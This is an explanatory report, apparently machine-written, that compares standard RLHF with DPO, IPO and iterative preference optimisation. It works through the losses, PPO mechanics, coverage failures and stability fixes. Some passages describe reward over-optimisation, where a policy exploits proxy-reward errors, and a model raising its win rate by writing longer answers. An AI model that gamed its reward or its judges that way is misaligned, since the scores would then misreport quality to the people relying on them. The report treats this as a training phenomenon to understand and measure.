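# Iterative and distributional preference optimisation compared with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback

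## How a language model is trained from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule but that people recognise when comparing two answers, such as a helpful tone. ChatGPT made the method famous. In the standard version, developers fit one scoring network to the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers with high scores.

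Two families of methods depart from standard RLHF. Iterative methods train the model in rounds, each on answers it has just produced, and either another model or the model itself judges those answers. Distributional methods represent how people's opinions vary, whereas standard RLHF reduces them to one average score. Both families take most of their mathematics from standard RLHF, so this report explains standard RLHF first.

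### From imitation to comparison

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the name and then rambles about governors, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the worst of this behaviour. Developers collect good answers to many prompts and train the model to predict them word by word, which teaches it the question-and-answer format.

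Unlike imitation, training on comparisons uses judgments of whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid. Lambert says this stage mainly teaches style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process, which usually includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, which is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, is used in later steps to measure how far the policy has moved.

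### One score per answer

In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a labeller picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links these choices to scores. It assumes that each answer y has a hidden score r(y), and that only the difference between two scores matters:

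P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a 2-point gap raises this to 88 per cent. Certainty would require an infinite gap, which causes problems later.

The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. For a pair with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, the training loss is

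reward-model loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero.

Bradley–Terry makes the strong assumption that a single score per answer can account for people's preferences. This rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that real preferences do form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that annotators differ from one another. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability as an average over the people who might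 have been asked, which makes differences between annotators easy to miss. A figure of 73 per cent may therefore mean that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer the first answer, or that everyone wavers and picks it about three times in four, and the reward model learns the same gap between the scores in both cases.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to maximise

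average reward of π's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was fitted to, and a policy without a penalty could put all its probability on one high-scoring answer. A larger weight β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Some papers use the inverse weight, η = 1/β.

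This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution q by reweighting the reference model:

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra turn the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique optimum.

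If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/β). At β = 1 that is a factor of 2.7, and the split moves from 50/50 to 73/27. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4 and the split is 88/12. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that 73 per cent of choices favour the better answer, so the policy happens to reproduce the split of opinion at β = 1 and exaggerates it at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the better answer gets 99.995 per cent, so the answer that 27 per cent of choices favour almost disappears from the model's output, even though the reward is exactly right and the optimiser has found the optimal policy.

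Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers to sum over. Standard RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely.

### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for q and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

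r(y) = β · log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

This looks useless, because Z is still there. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β · log Z. Subtracting removes it:

r(w) − r(l) = β · [log(q(w)/π₀(w)) − log(q(l)/π₀(l))]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can report. The last step puts the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown optimum q and fits it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. Write h for the policy's log-ratio gap:

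h = log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))

DPO loss = −log σ(β · h)

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, and shrinks as the model corrects that ranking. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

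The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the probability of the preferred answer can fall during training as long as that of the rejected answer falls faster. Lambert points this out in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject. When both probabilities fall, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

A DPO policy also contains a reward model. The quantity β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) scores any answer, and the difference between two scores predicts a preference. In the two-answer example, a policy that has moved from 50/50 to 73/27 at β = 1 assigns scores of 0.38 and −0.62, recovering the reward gap of 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that for every reward function that fits Bradley–Terry, some policy encodes the same rewards up to an added constant for each prompt. A reward model contained in the policy is called an implicit preference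 model, while an explicit one is a separate network. Some iterative methods use the implicit model to label new data.

It is less clear how well such a policy judges answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately these policies ranked pairs of answers with how good their own answers were. They found no discernible relationship among models of the same size.

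In theory, DPO and standard RLHF have the same optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this holds even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the reward fit has a finite solution. Any difference in practice has to come from limited data, imperfect fitting, or where the answers come from, which the proof does not cover.

### IPO: a finite target

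The condition that a finite solution exists often fails. Most datasets hold one label per pair, so each preference appears unanimous, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as h grows, and the rejected answer's probability approaches zero whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. Over ten runs with different random seeds, DPO ended with all its probability on the top answer at every β they tried. They suggest that standard RLHF is less affected because, in practice, the reward network underfits and never reaches infinite gaps.

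Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It drops Bradley–Terry and maximises the chance that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) spells out the reward this implies: an answer's average chance of beating the reference model's answers. That number lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot run off to infinity. The optimum has the familiar shape, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes as the reference model times the exponential of this win probability divided by β. The loss on a pair is

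IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

IPO moves the gap h to a fixed width, whereas DPO makes it as wide as possible. When labels on the same pair disagree, IPO averages the targets of plus and minus 1/(2β), so an even split leaves the policy at the reference model. The table gives the optimum for two answers that start out equally likely.

| Loss | β | 73% prefer the first answer | Everyone prefers the first answer |
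|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 73/27 | 100/0 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 88/12 | 100/0 |
| IPO | 1 | 56/44 | 62/38 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 61/39 | 73/27 |

IPO's fixed target has two drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that using one target for every pair strengthens the training signal on close calls and weakens it on clear ones. The target is also relative to the reference model, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) stresses. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 148. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 200 times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the rejected answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of hundreds of word probabilities, so ratios of that size need not be rare.

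Raheja and Pochhi write the loss with a target of 1/β, as do Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues in their 2024 paper. A β of 0.2 in their notation is a β of 0.1 here.

### Where the answers come from

All of these losses can be used with answers from any source. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, collected once. DPO in its original form is offline. The reference model generates pairs of answers, people label which one they prefer, and the model is trained on those labelled pairs. Many users instead take a public dataset whose answers came from other models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues advise them to fine-tune on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model more closely resembles the source of the data.

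On-policy training uses answers from the current policy. The reinforcement-learning stage of standard RLHF is on-policy because each update samples new answers and scores them. However, the reward model that scores them is usually trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, so the human judgements are offline. People debating "online" methods often don't distinguish between sampling new answers and collecting new human judgements.

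Iterative training lies between training on a fixed dataset and online reinforcement learning. The policy writes a batch of answers, a judge compares them, an offline loss such as DPO trains on the comparisons, and the new policy writes the next batch. Within a round, the data become slightly out of date as the policy changes. The judge may be external (people, a reward model or another language model) or the model in training. Lambert explains in his lecture that with a fixed dataset, the data and β determine in advance how far DPO's solution lies from the reference model, while online reinforcement learning keeps adjusting as new samples come in.

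### How to tell whether training worked

Stability means that training converges, gives similar results across random seeds and settings, and keeps its gains as it continues. Final quality means how well the trained model performs by a standard it was not trained on. Researchers measure both in several ways, each of which can mislead.

KL distance from the reference model measures how far the policy has moved. In the example above, the 73/27 policy is 0.11 nats away (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms) and the 88/12 policy is 0.33 nats away. The measure works well within one method but poorly across methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n moves only about 6 nats from the reference model for n = 1,000,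 while reinforcement learning moves much further for a similar effect. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The 50/50 policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the 73/27 policy 0.58 and the 88/12 policy 0.37. In entropy collapse, entropy falls towards zero as the policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer or a few. Low entropy alone does not show a fault, since some questions have only one right answer.

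Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. It is usually the main measure of quality, and it depends on both the judge and the opponent. Human and machine judges can favour longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by learning to write longer ones.

In controlled experiments, researchers often replace human labellers entirely. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check its gold score at any point, which would be very expensive with human labellers. The drawback is that a gold model's labels lack the inconsistencies and differences of opinion found in human labels.

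Repeated runs show whether a result is luck, so any comparison of two methods based on a single run of each deserves some suspicion. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran each of their small experiments with ten random seeds and reported 95 per cent confidence intervals. Their experiments had only three possible answers, so repeating them took little compute. Repeating runs with a large language model takes much more.

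### Over-optimisation

The gold-model set-up let Gao and colleagues measure over-optimisation, a concern throughout this subject. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while quality by the true standard declines. As they trained a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, flattened and then fell.

With d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

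gain = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). On the same curve it is back to nothing at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. For best-of-n the fit was d · (a − b · d), which returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak.

Two causes are usually suspected when answers score highly without being better. First, a policy in training produces answers unlike those the reward model was fitted to, and some of them get high scores by mistake. Second, the reward model may have learned to reward a feature, such as length, that only correlated with quality in the data. Reinforcement learning finds such errors because it searches for whatever scores well.

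The KL penalty does not solve the problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner along the same curve without raising it, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to settings. More comparisons did help, and with fewer than roughly 2,000, their reward models barely beat chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since added the number of comparisons to the formula. In their model, the best possible gain for M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Beyond a budget of about log M, extra movement brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, collecting more comparisons raises the best possible gain slowly. In the most favourable version of their bound, going from 30,000 to 300,000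 comparisons raises it by about 10 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data side of this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. For the smallest proxy, it barely differed from plain log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact law. The experiments also selected among or reweighted fixed samples rather than training a policy. The theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about the rewards. Iterative methods deliberately break that assumption, because each round compares answers from a policy that earlier judgements have improved. Aouad and colleagues leave open whether this lifts the ceiling and name adaptive collection as future work.

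Methods that do without a reward model can also over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss of the same kind, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell with KL under all three losses. With a loose penalty, the best model often appeared after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Win rates fell less under IPO, with little or no decline at the largest model size. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple parabola in d, so the results support the general rise and fall rather than that particular formula.

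### Where the positions part

Defenders of standard RLHF hold that a separate reward model, used to score the policy's current answers, is worth the resources it requires. Advocates of iterative methods keep a simple loss such as DPO or IPO and refresh the data in rounds, using either an external judge or the model itself to compare answers. Those who favour distributional methods object to reducing preferences to a single average score. Some want to model how preferences vary and protect people whose preferences the average would override, while others want the model's answers to reproduce the population's split of opinion. Others start from cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and look for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

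Researchers disagree about whether fresh answers themselves help or only the extra judging that comes with them, and, if freshness does help, why. They also disagree about whether training stays stable when a model repeatedly learns from its own output, and about which method gives the better final model. The last question depends on whether "better" means a higher average win rate or a fairer account of what different people want.

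## The case for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning

DPO removes two parts of standard RLHF: the reward model, which can score answers nobody has compared, and the reinforcement learning loop, which trains the policy on answers it has just generated. Defenders of standard RLHF argue that both parts improve the final model. Critics reply that the loop takes a lot of compute and breaks easily. Much of this argument is about PPO, so this section starts with a single PPO step.

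### One step of PPO

Reinforcement learning treats an answer as a series of decisions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action as choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). The first two generations of Llama models have about 32,000 tokens to choose from at each step.

In each PPO step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model gives each finished answer one score. The training program then subtracts a KL penalty, which at each token is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, β is 0.1, and the policy makes the answer 148 times as likely as the reference model does. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the token penalties add up to about 0.5 and the net reward is about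 1.5.

Whether a net reward of 1.5 is good depends on the prompt. A fourth network, the value network, predicts the net reward the policy will get on average, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the value network predicted 1.2, the advantage is 0.3, and PPO makes the answer more likely. Without this baseline, if all the policy's answers scored between 8 and 10, PPO would make every answer the policy wrote more likely, including the worst ones. The value network makes a new prediction after each token, and a formula called generalised advantage estimation combines these predictions with the final reward, so different tokens in one answer can have different advantages.

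The last part of the step is the update. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.36. If its advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.24. Clipping matters because PPO usually takes several optimisation steps on the same batch, and by the later ones the policy has already changed. The value network also trains on the batch, by reducing the squared error of its predictions. Then the policy writes new answers.

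Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the value network by having the policy write several answers to each prompt and using their average score as the baseline. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, subtracting the average gives −1, 0, 0 and 1, and GRPO divides these by the standard deviation of the scores to get the advantages. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and a group whose answers all score the same provides no signal.

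### What a reward model adds

A fixed set of comparisons covers few of the answers a policy might produce. A reward model trained on those comparisons can score any answer, so developers can train the policy on prompts that have no human labels. Before they do, they can measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, check whether it favours long answers, and cap extreme scores. DPO's implicit preference model is part of the policy, so developers cannot correct one without changing the other.

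Developers can also refit a reward model on fresh human labels once the policy writes answers unlike those that people compared before. RLHF was done in rounds like this from early on, before iterative DPO existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which popularised RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons throughout training and kept refitting the reward model to them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues updated a language model and its reward model roughly every week with new human comparisons. These early rounds were slow and expensive because people had to make the new comparisons.

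One objection to using a separate reward model is that it contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, where they prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and the optimisation is exact.

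Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts gave a different result. They fitted a reward model to the same comparisons they had used to train a DPO policy, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. The DPO policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and a second run of DPO trained on the best and worst. The summaries improved, as judged by GPT-4o, across three random seeds and without new human labels.

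Swamy and colleagues suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn the scoring rule from fewer comparisons than learning the policy directly would take. Two of their findings fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. Separate reward models also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit ones. However, both arms of the experiment used DPO to optimise the policy, so the results support having a separate reward model but are not evidence for PPO.

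### The answer that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, with three possible answers, in which DPO fails and PPO does not. The reference model gives each of the first two answers half the time and never gives the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second.

Let a and b be the policy's probabilities for the first and second answers. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

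DPO loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The formula does not include the third answer's probability. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is nonzero, however small a is.

| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss can be lower for the wrong policy well before it reaches zero. At β = 1, a policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 has a loss of 0.105, while one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899 has a loss of 0.010.

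PPO avoids the third answer because the reference model gives it zero probability, and the RLHF optimum multiplies that probability by exp(r/β), which is finite, so it stays at zero. RLHF also calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty applies as soon as the policy produces answers outside the data.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a set of comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. DPO can therefore reach any solution that exploits an error in the reward model, as well as others. In a test with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO away from them.

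The three-answer example is extreme, because a real language model gives every answer some probability. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, also object that it requires unanimous preferences and allows the implicit rewards to be wrong by any amount. They construct a version that avoids both problems. Suppose that β = 1 and that the ideal policy gives the first two answers 73 and 27 per cent, so their true rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Suppose also that DPO's implicit rewards are both too low by 0.1. The gap between them is still 1, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But the two probabilities fall to 66 and 24 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent goes to the answer that the reference model never gives, which makes the KL distance infinite.

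RLHF also has to assume that the reward model's scores are bounded. If the reward model gave the third answer an infinite score, PPO would choose it. Song and colleagues consider infinite scores unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise them. They prove that if every score lies between −R and R, the RLHF policy stays within 2R/β nats of the reference model. This bound can be loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it is 100 nats, more than the 69 nats they measured for a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO policy.

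Their main theorem concerns coverage, meaning how well the reference model's answers include those a trained policy might give. The error bound for DPO grows with the largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y) that any policy could have on any answer. The bound for RLHF depends only on policies within the KL limit, so it is never worse and may be far better. This gives RLHF an advantage when the comparisons are not varied enough.

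Song and colleagues tested the mechanism by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on freshly sampled, unlabelled answers. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the distance from the reference model fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 44 to 50.5 per cent, averaged over three seeds. They acknowledge that published PPO results on the same task are still higher.

### Which network is too weak

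The two methods might differ because of coverage, and also because real networks cannot represent every reward function or every policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses the consequences of this second limitation, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

If the reward model can represent the true rewards but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF finds the best policy available. DPO may find a worse one, and training it on fresh answers does not always fix this. If the reward model is the weaker network, DPO does better because it fits the policy directly to the comparisons and avoids the reward model's errors. This is plausible in practice, since OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. However, Swamy and colleagues' results with small reward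 models suggest that a smaller network is not necessarily too weak. When both networks are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and DPO on fresh answers can outperform both.

Shi and colleagues find that RLHF can have an advantage when data is limited, even if both networks are strong enough. Suppose the reward depends on only k of an answer's d features. After n comparisons, a reward model that uses this fact has an error of order k · log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are 69 and 1,000. The proof uses a linear model and a fitting method designed to pick out a few features. A neural reward model may not do the same, so the result shows how RLHF could need less data but doesn't establish that it generally does.

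### Why PPO has a reputation for fragility

Raheja and Pochhi repeat the common complaint that PPO is unstable, needs careful tuning and requires several copies of the model. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the policy, reference model, reward model and value network together take nearly four times the memory of the policy alone if all four are about the same size. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

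PPO also has many settings, including the learning rate, β, the clipping range, the batch size and the number of passes over each batch. If the reward rises and then collapses, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends cutting the learning rate by a factor of two to five or raising β. If the KL distance passes 15 nats, it recommends cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten. As the first of these rules of thumb shows, one symptom can have more than one cause, which makes tuning slow.

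Some failures come from the software rather than the algorithm. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) lists small inconsistencies in numerical precision, or in synchronising copies of the model's weights, among the causes of stalled rewards and runaway KL. These problems often appear only after long training has already used a great deal of computing power.

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a case of this kind in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. PPO calculates ρ from the difference between two log-probabilities. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, can represent log-probabilities near −10 only in steps of about 0.06, so rounding alone can change ρ by 6 per cent, compared with a clipping range of 20 per cent. In the small models, some probability ratios exceeded a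 million during the first optimisation steps. Using 32-bit numbers throughout solved the problem. Another fault in some implementations froze the weights that PPO was supposed to train.

A more basic difficulty is that the reward model gives one score to an answer that may contain hundreds of tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) notes that all the tokens' advantages then tend to have the same sign, especially when the value network predicts badly. Rewarding a good answer that contains one false sentence therefore makes that sentence more likely too. GRPO avoids the value network's errors but still has this problem. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also describes GRPO's stability as highly sensitive to settings.

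### Remedies within PPO

Xu and colleagues added three remedies to PPO one after another. They tested each version on a dialogue task, where a separate reward model scored the results, and on the APPS programming benchmark. On APPS, the training reward came from running the code, not from a learned reward model. The table shows the share of introductory APPS problems the model solved within five attempts.

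| Training | APPS problems solved | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| Plus advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| Plus large batches | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| Plus a moving reference model | 44.4% | 0.718 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread, so that the size of an update does not depend on the units of the reward. Large batches average out noise. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty does not keep the policy close to its starting point as it improves. Plain PPO made the model much worse on the programming problems and these three changes reversed the decline, but they made little difference on dialogue. A poor PPO result may therefore reflect a poor set-up, though how much the set-up matters depends on the task.

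Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, trace much of the remaining instability to the value network. One cause is that developers often exclude answers cut off by the length limit, because their rewards are unreliable. If these answers are also excluded from the value network's training, PPO maximises the average reward of finished answers only. Suppose unfinished answers receive a reward of 0. A policy that finishes one answer in ten and receives 0.9 for each finished answer then looks better than one that always finishes and receives 0.6, although its overall average is 0.09. In one of the paper's coding runs, nearly all the answers ended up unfinished. The remedy is to exclude unfinished answers from the policy's update but keep them in the value network's training.

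Another cause is uneven noise. Rewards vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, and the variable prompts increasingly dominate the value network's updates as its predictions improve. Zhou and colleagues weight each prompt in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. They also train the value network on somewhat smaller batches, so that when an outlier causes an oversized update and the program scales it down, fewer other answers are affected. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' advice about large batches, since Zhou and colleagues still collect 512 or more answers at a time and split them up only for the value network.

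With all three changes, training stayed stable for 200 to 300 updates on coding, mathematics and search tasks, and the best validation scores were 2 to 15 per cent higher than plain PPO's in relative terms. Each method had only one run per task, which is weak evidence of stability. The tasks also had rewards that a program could check, so it is uncertain how much the changes would help with a reward model fitted to human preferences.

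### Combining the two restraints

Clipping keeps the policy close to the one that wrote the current batch, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two increasingly conflict, because the policy must stay near two models that are drifting apart. They replace both restraints with a single weighted penalty and maximise

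average advantage − β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)]

where πₜ is the policy at the start of the update and α is between 0 and 1. This is the same as penalising distance from one blended model, whose probabilities are proportional to π₀^α · πₜ^(1 − α). If the reference model splits two answers 50/50 and the current policy splits them 90/10, then at α = 0.5 the blend is 75/25. As the policy improves, the blend moves with it.

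If training converges, the new policy equals πₜ and is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(αβ)). Leaving aside the normalisation of advantages, this is the ordinary RLHF optimum with the smaller penalty weight αβ. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values that He and colleagues tried, the eventual weight is only 0.005. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a looser penalty that the policy approaches in small, safe steps. He and colleagues compare methods at different penalty strengths, but for their main method they report the blended KL rather than the distance from π₀, so the comparison does not rule out this explanation. When α is zero, nothing ties the policy to the reference model, and in their experiments it wrote needlessly long answers, 8 per cent of which never ended properly.

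Adding the combined penalty to PPO produced answers that a judge model preferred to ordinary PPO's about 59 per cent of the time. Their main method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), goes further and replaces the reinforcement-learning update with weighted fine-tuning. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline, as in GRPO. The policy then trains to imitate its own answers, each with the weight

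(π₀(y)/πₜ(y))^α · exp(A/β)

which the program caps at a fixed maximum. Answers with high advantages count for more, and answers that have become much likelier than under the reference model count for less.

Over three tasks and three seeds, DAR's answers beat the starting model's 92 per cent of the time on average, against 85 per cent for GRPO. Most of that lead came from summarisation, and the two methods scored almost the same on harmlessness. A large language model supplied the scores during training, so this comparison did not test a reward model fitted to human choices. He and colleagues also optimised the combined objective with reinforcement learning. In one version the reward collapsed, and in the PPO version the results varied much more between seeds than DAR's, so the combined penalty alone was not enough to make training stable. DAR keeps the numerical scores, the fresh answers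 and the tie to the reference model, and it trained more steadily even though it does not use PPO's value network or clipped update.

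## The case for repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation with an external judge

DPO can go wrong on answers that nobody compared. Iterative DPO uses the same loss but trains in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new answers, an external judge compares them, and the policy is trained on those comparisons. Advocates argue that this keeps the useful parts of RLHF, which are the fresh samples and the learned judge. It drops PPO's value network and its policy-gradient step, which adjusts the probability of each sampled answer according to its advantage.

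### One round, step by step

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Fit a preference model to an existing set of comparisons.
2. Sample K answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the answers with the preference model. Keep the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one.
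4. Train the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. Return to step 2 with new prompts and the updated policy.

Suppose the prompt asks how to stop a cast-iron pan from rusting, K is 4, and the judge gives these (invented) scores:

| Answer | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dry it at once and rub in a little oil | 2.1 | Preferred |
| Dry it well after washing | 1.3 | Discarded |
| Keep it in a cupboard | 0.4 | Discarded |
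| Leave it to soak overnight | −0.6 | Rejected |

The best answer scores 2.7 points higher than the worst, which under Bradley–Terry means a 94 per cent chance of being preferred. DPO uses only the order of the two answers. While the policy still equals the reference model, the log-ratio gap h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the oil answer 2.7 times as likely and the soaking answer 1/55 as likely, h rises to 5 and, at β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47.

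In the next round the policy rarely recommends soaking. Its four answers might score 2.4, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.1, and the one scoring 1.1 becomes the rejected answer, although it would have outscored two of the four answers in the first round.

A larger K, the number of answers sampled, gives a clearer contrast between the best and worst answers. With two answers, the better one lands on average at the 67th percentile of the policy's range and the worse one at the 33rd. With four, the best and worst land at the 80th and 20th, with eight at the 89th and 11th, and with sixteen at the 94th and 6th. Each doubling of K doubles the compute needed for sampling and widens the contrast by less than the previous doubling did.

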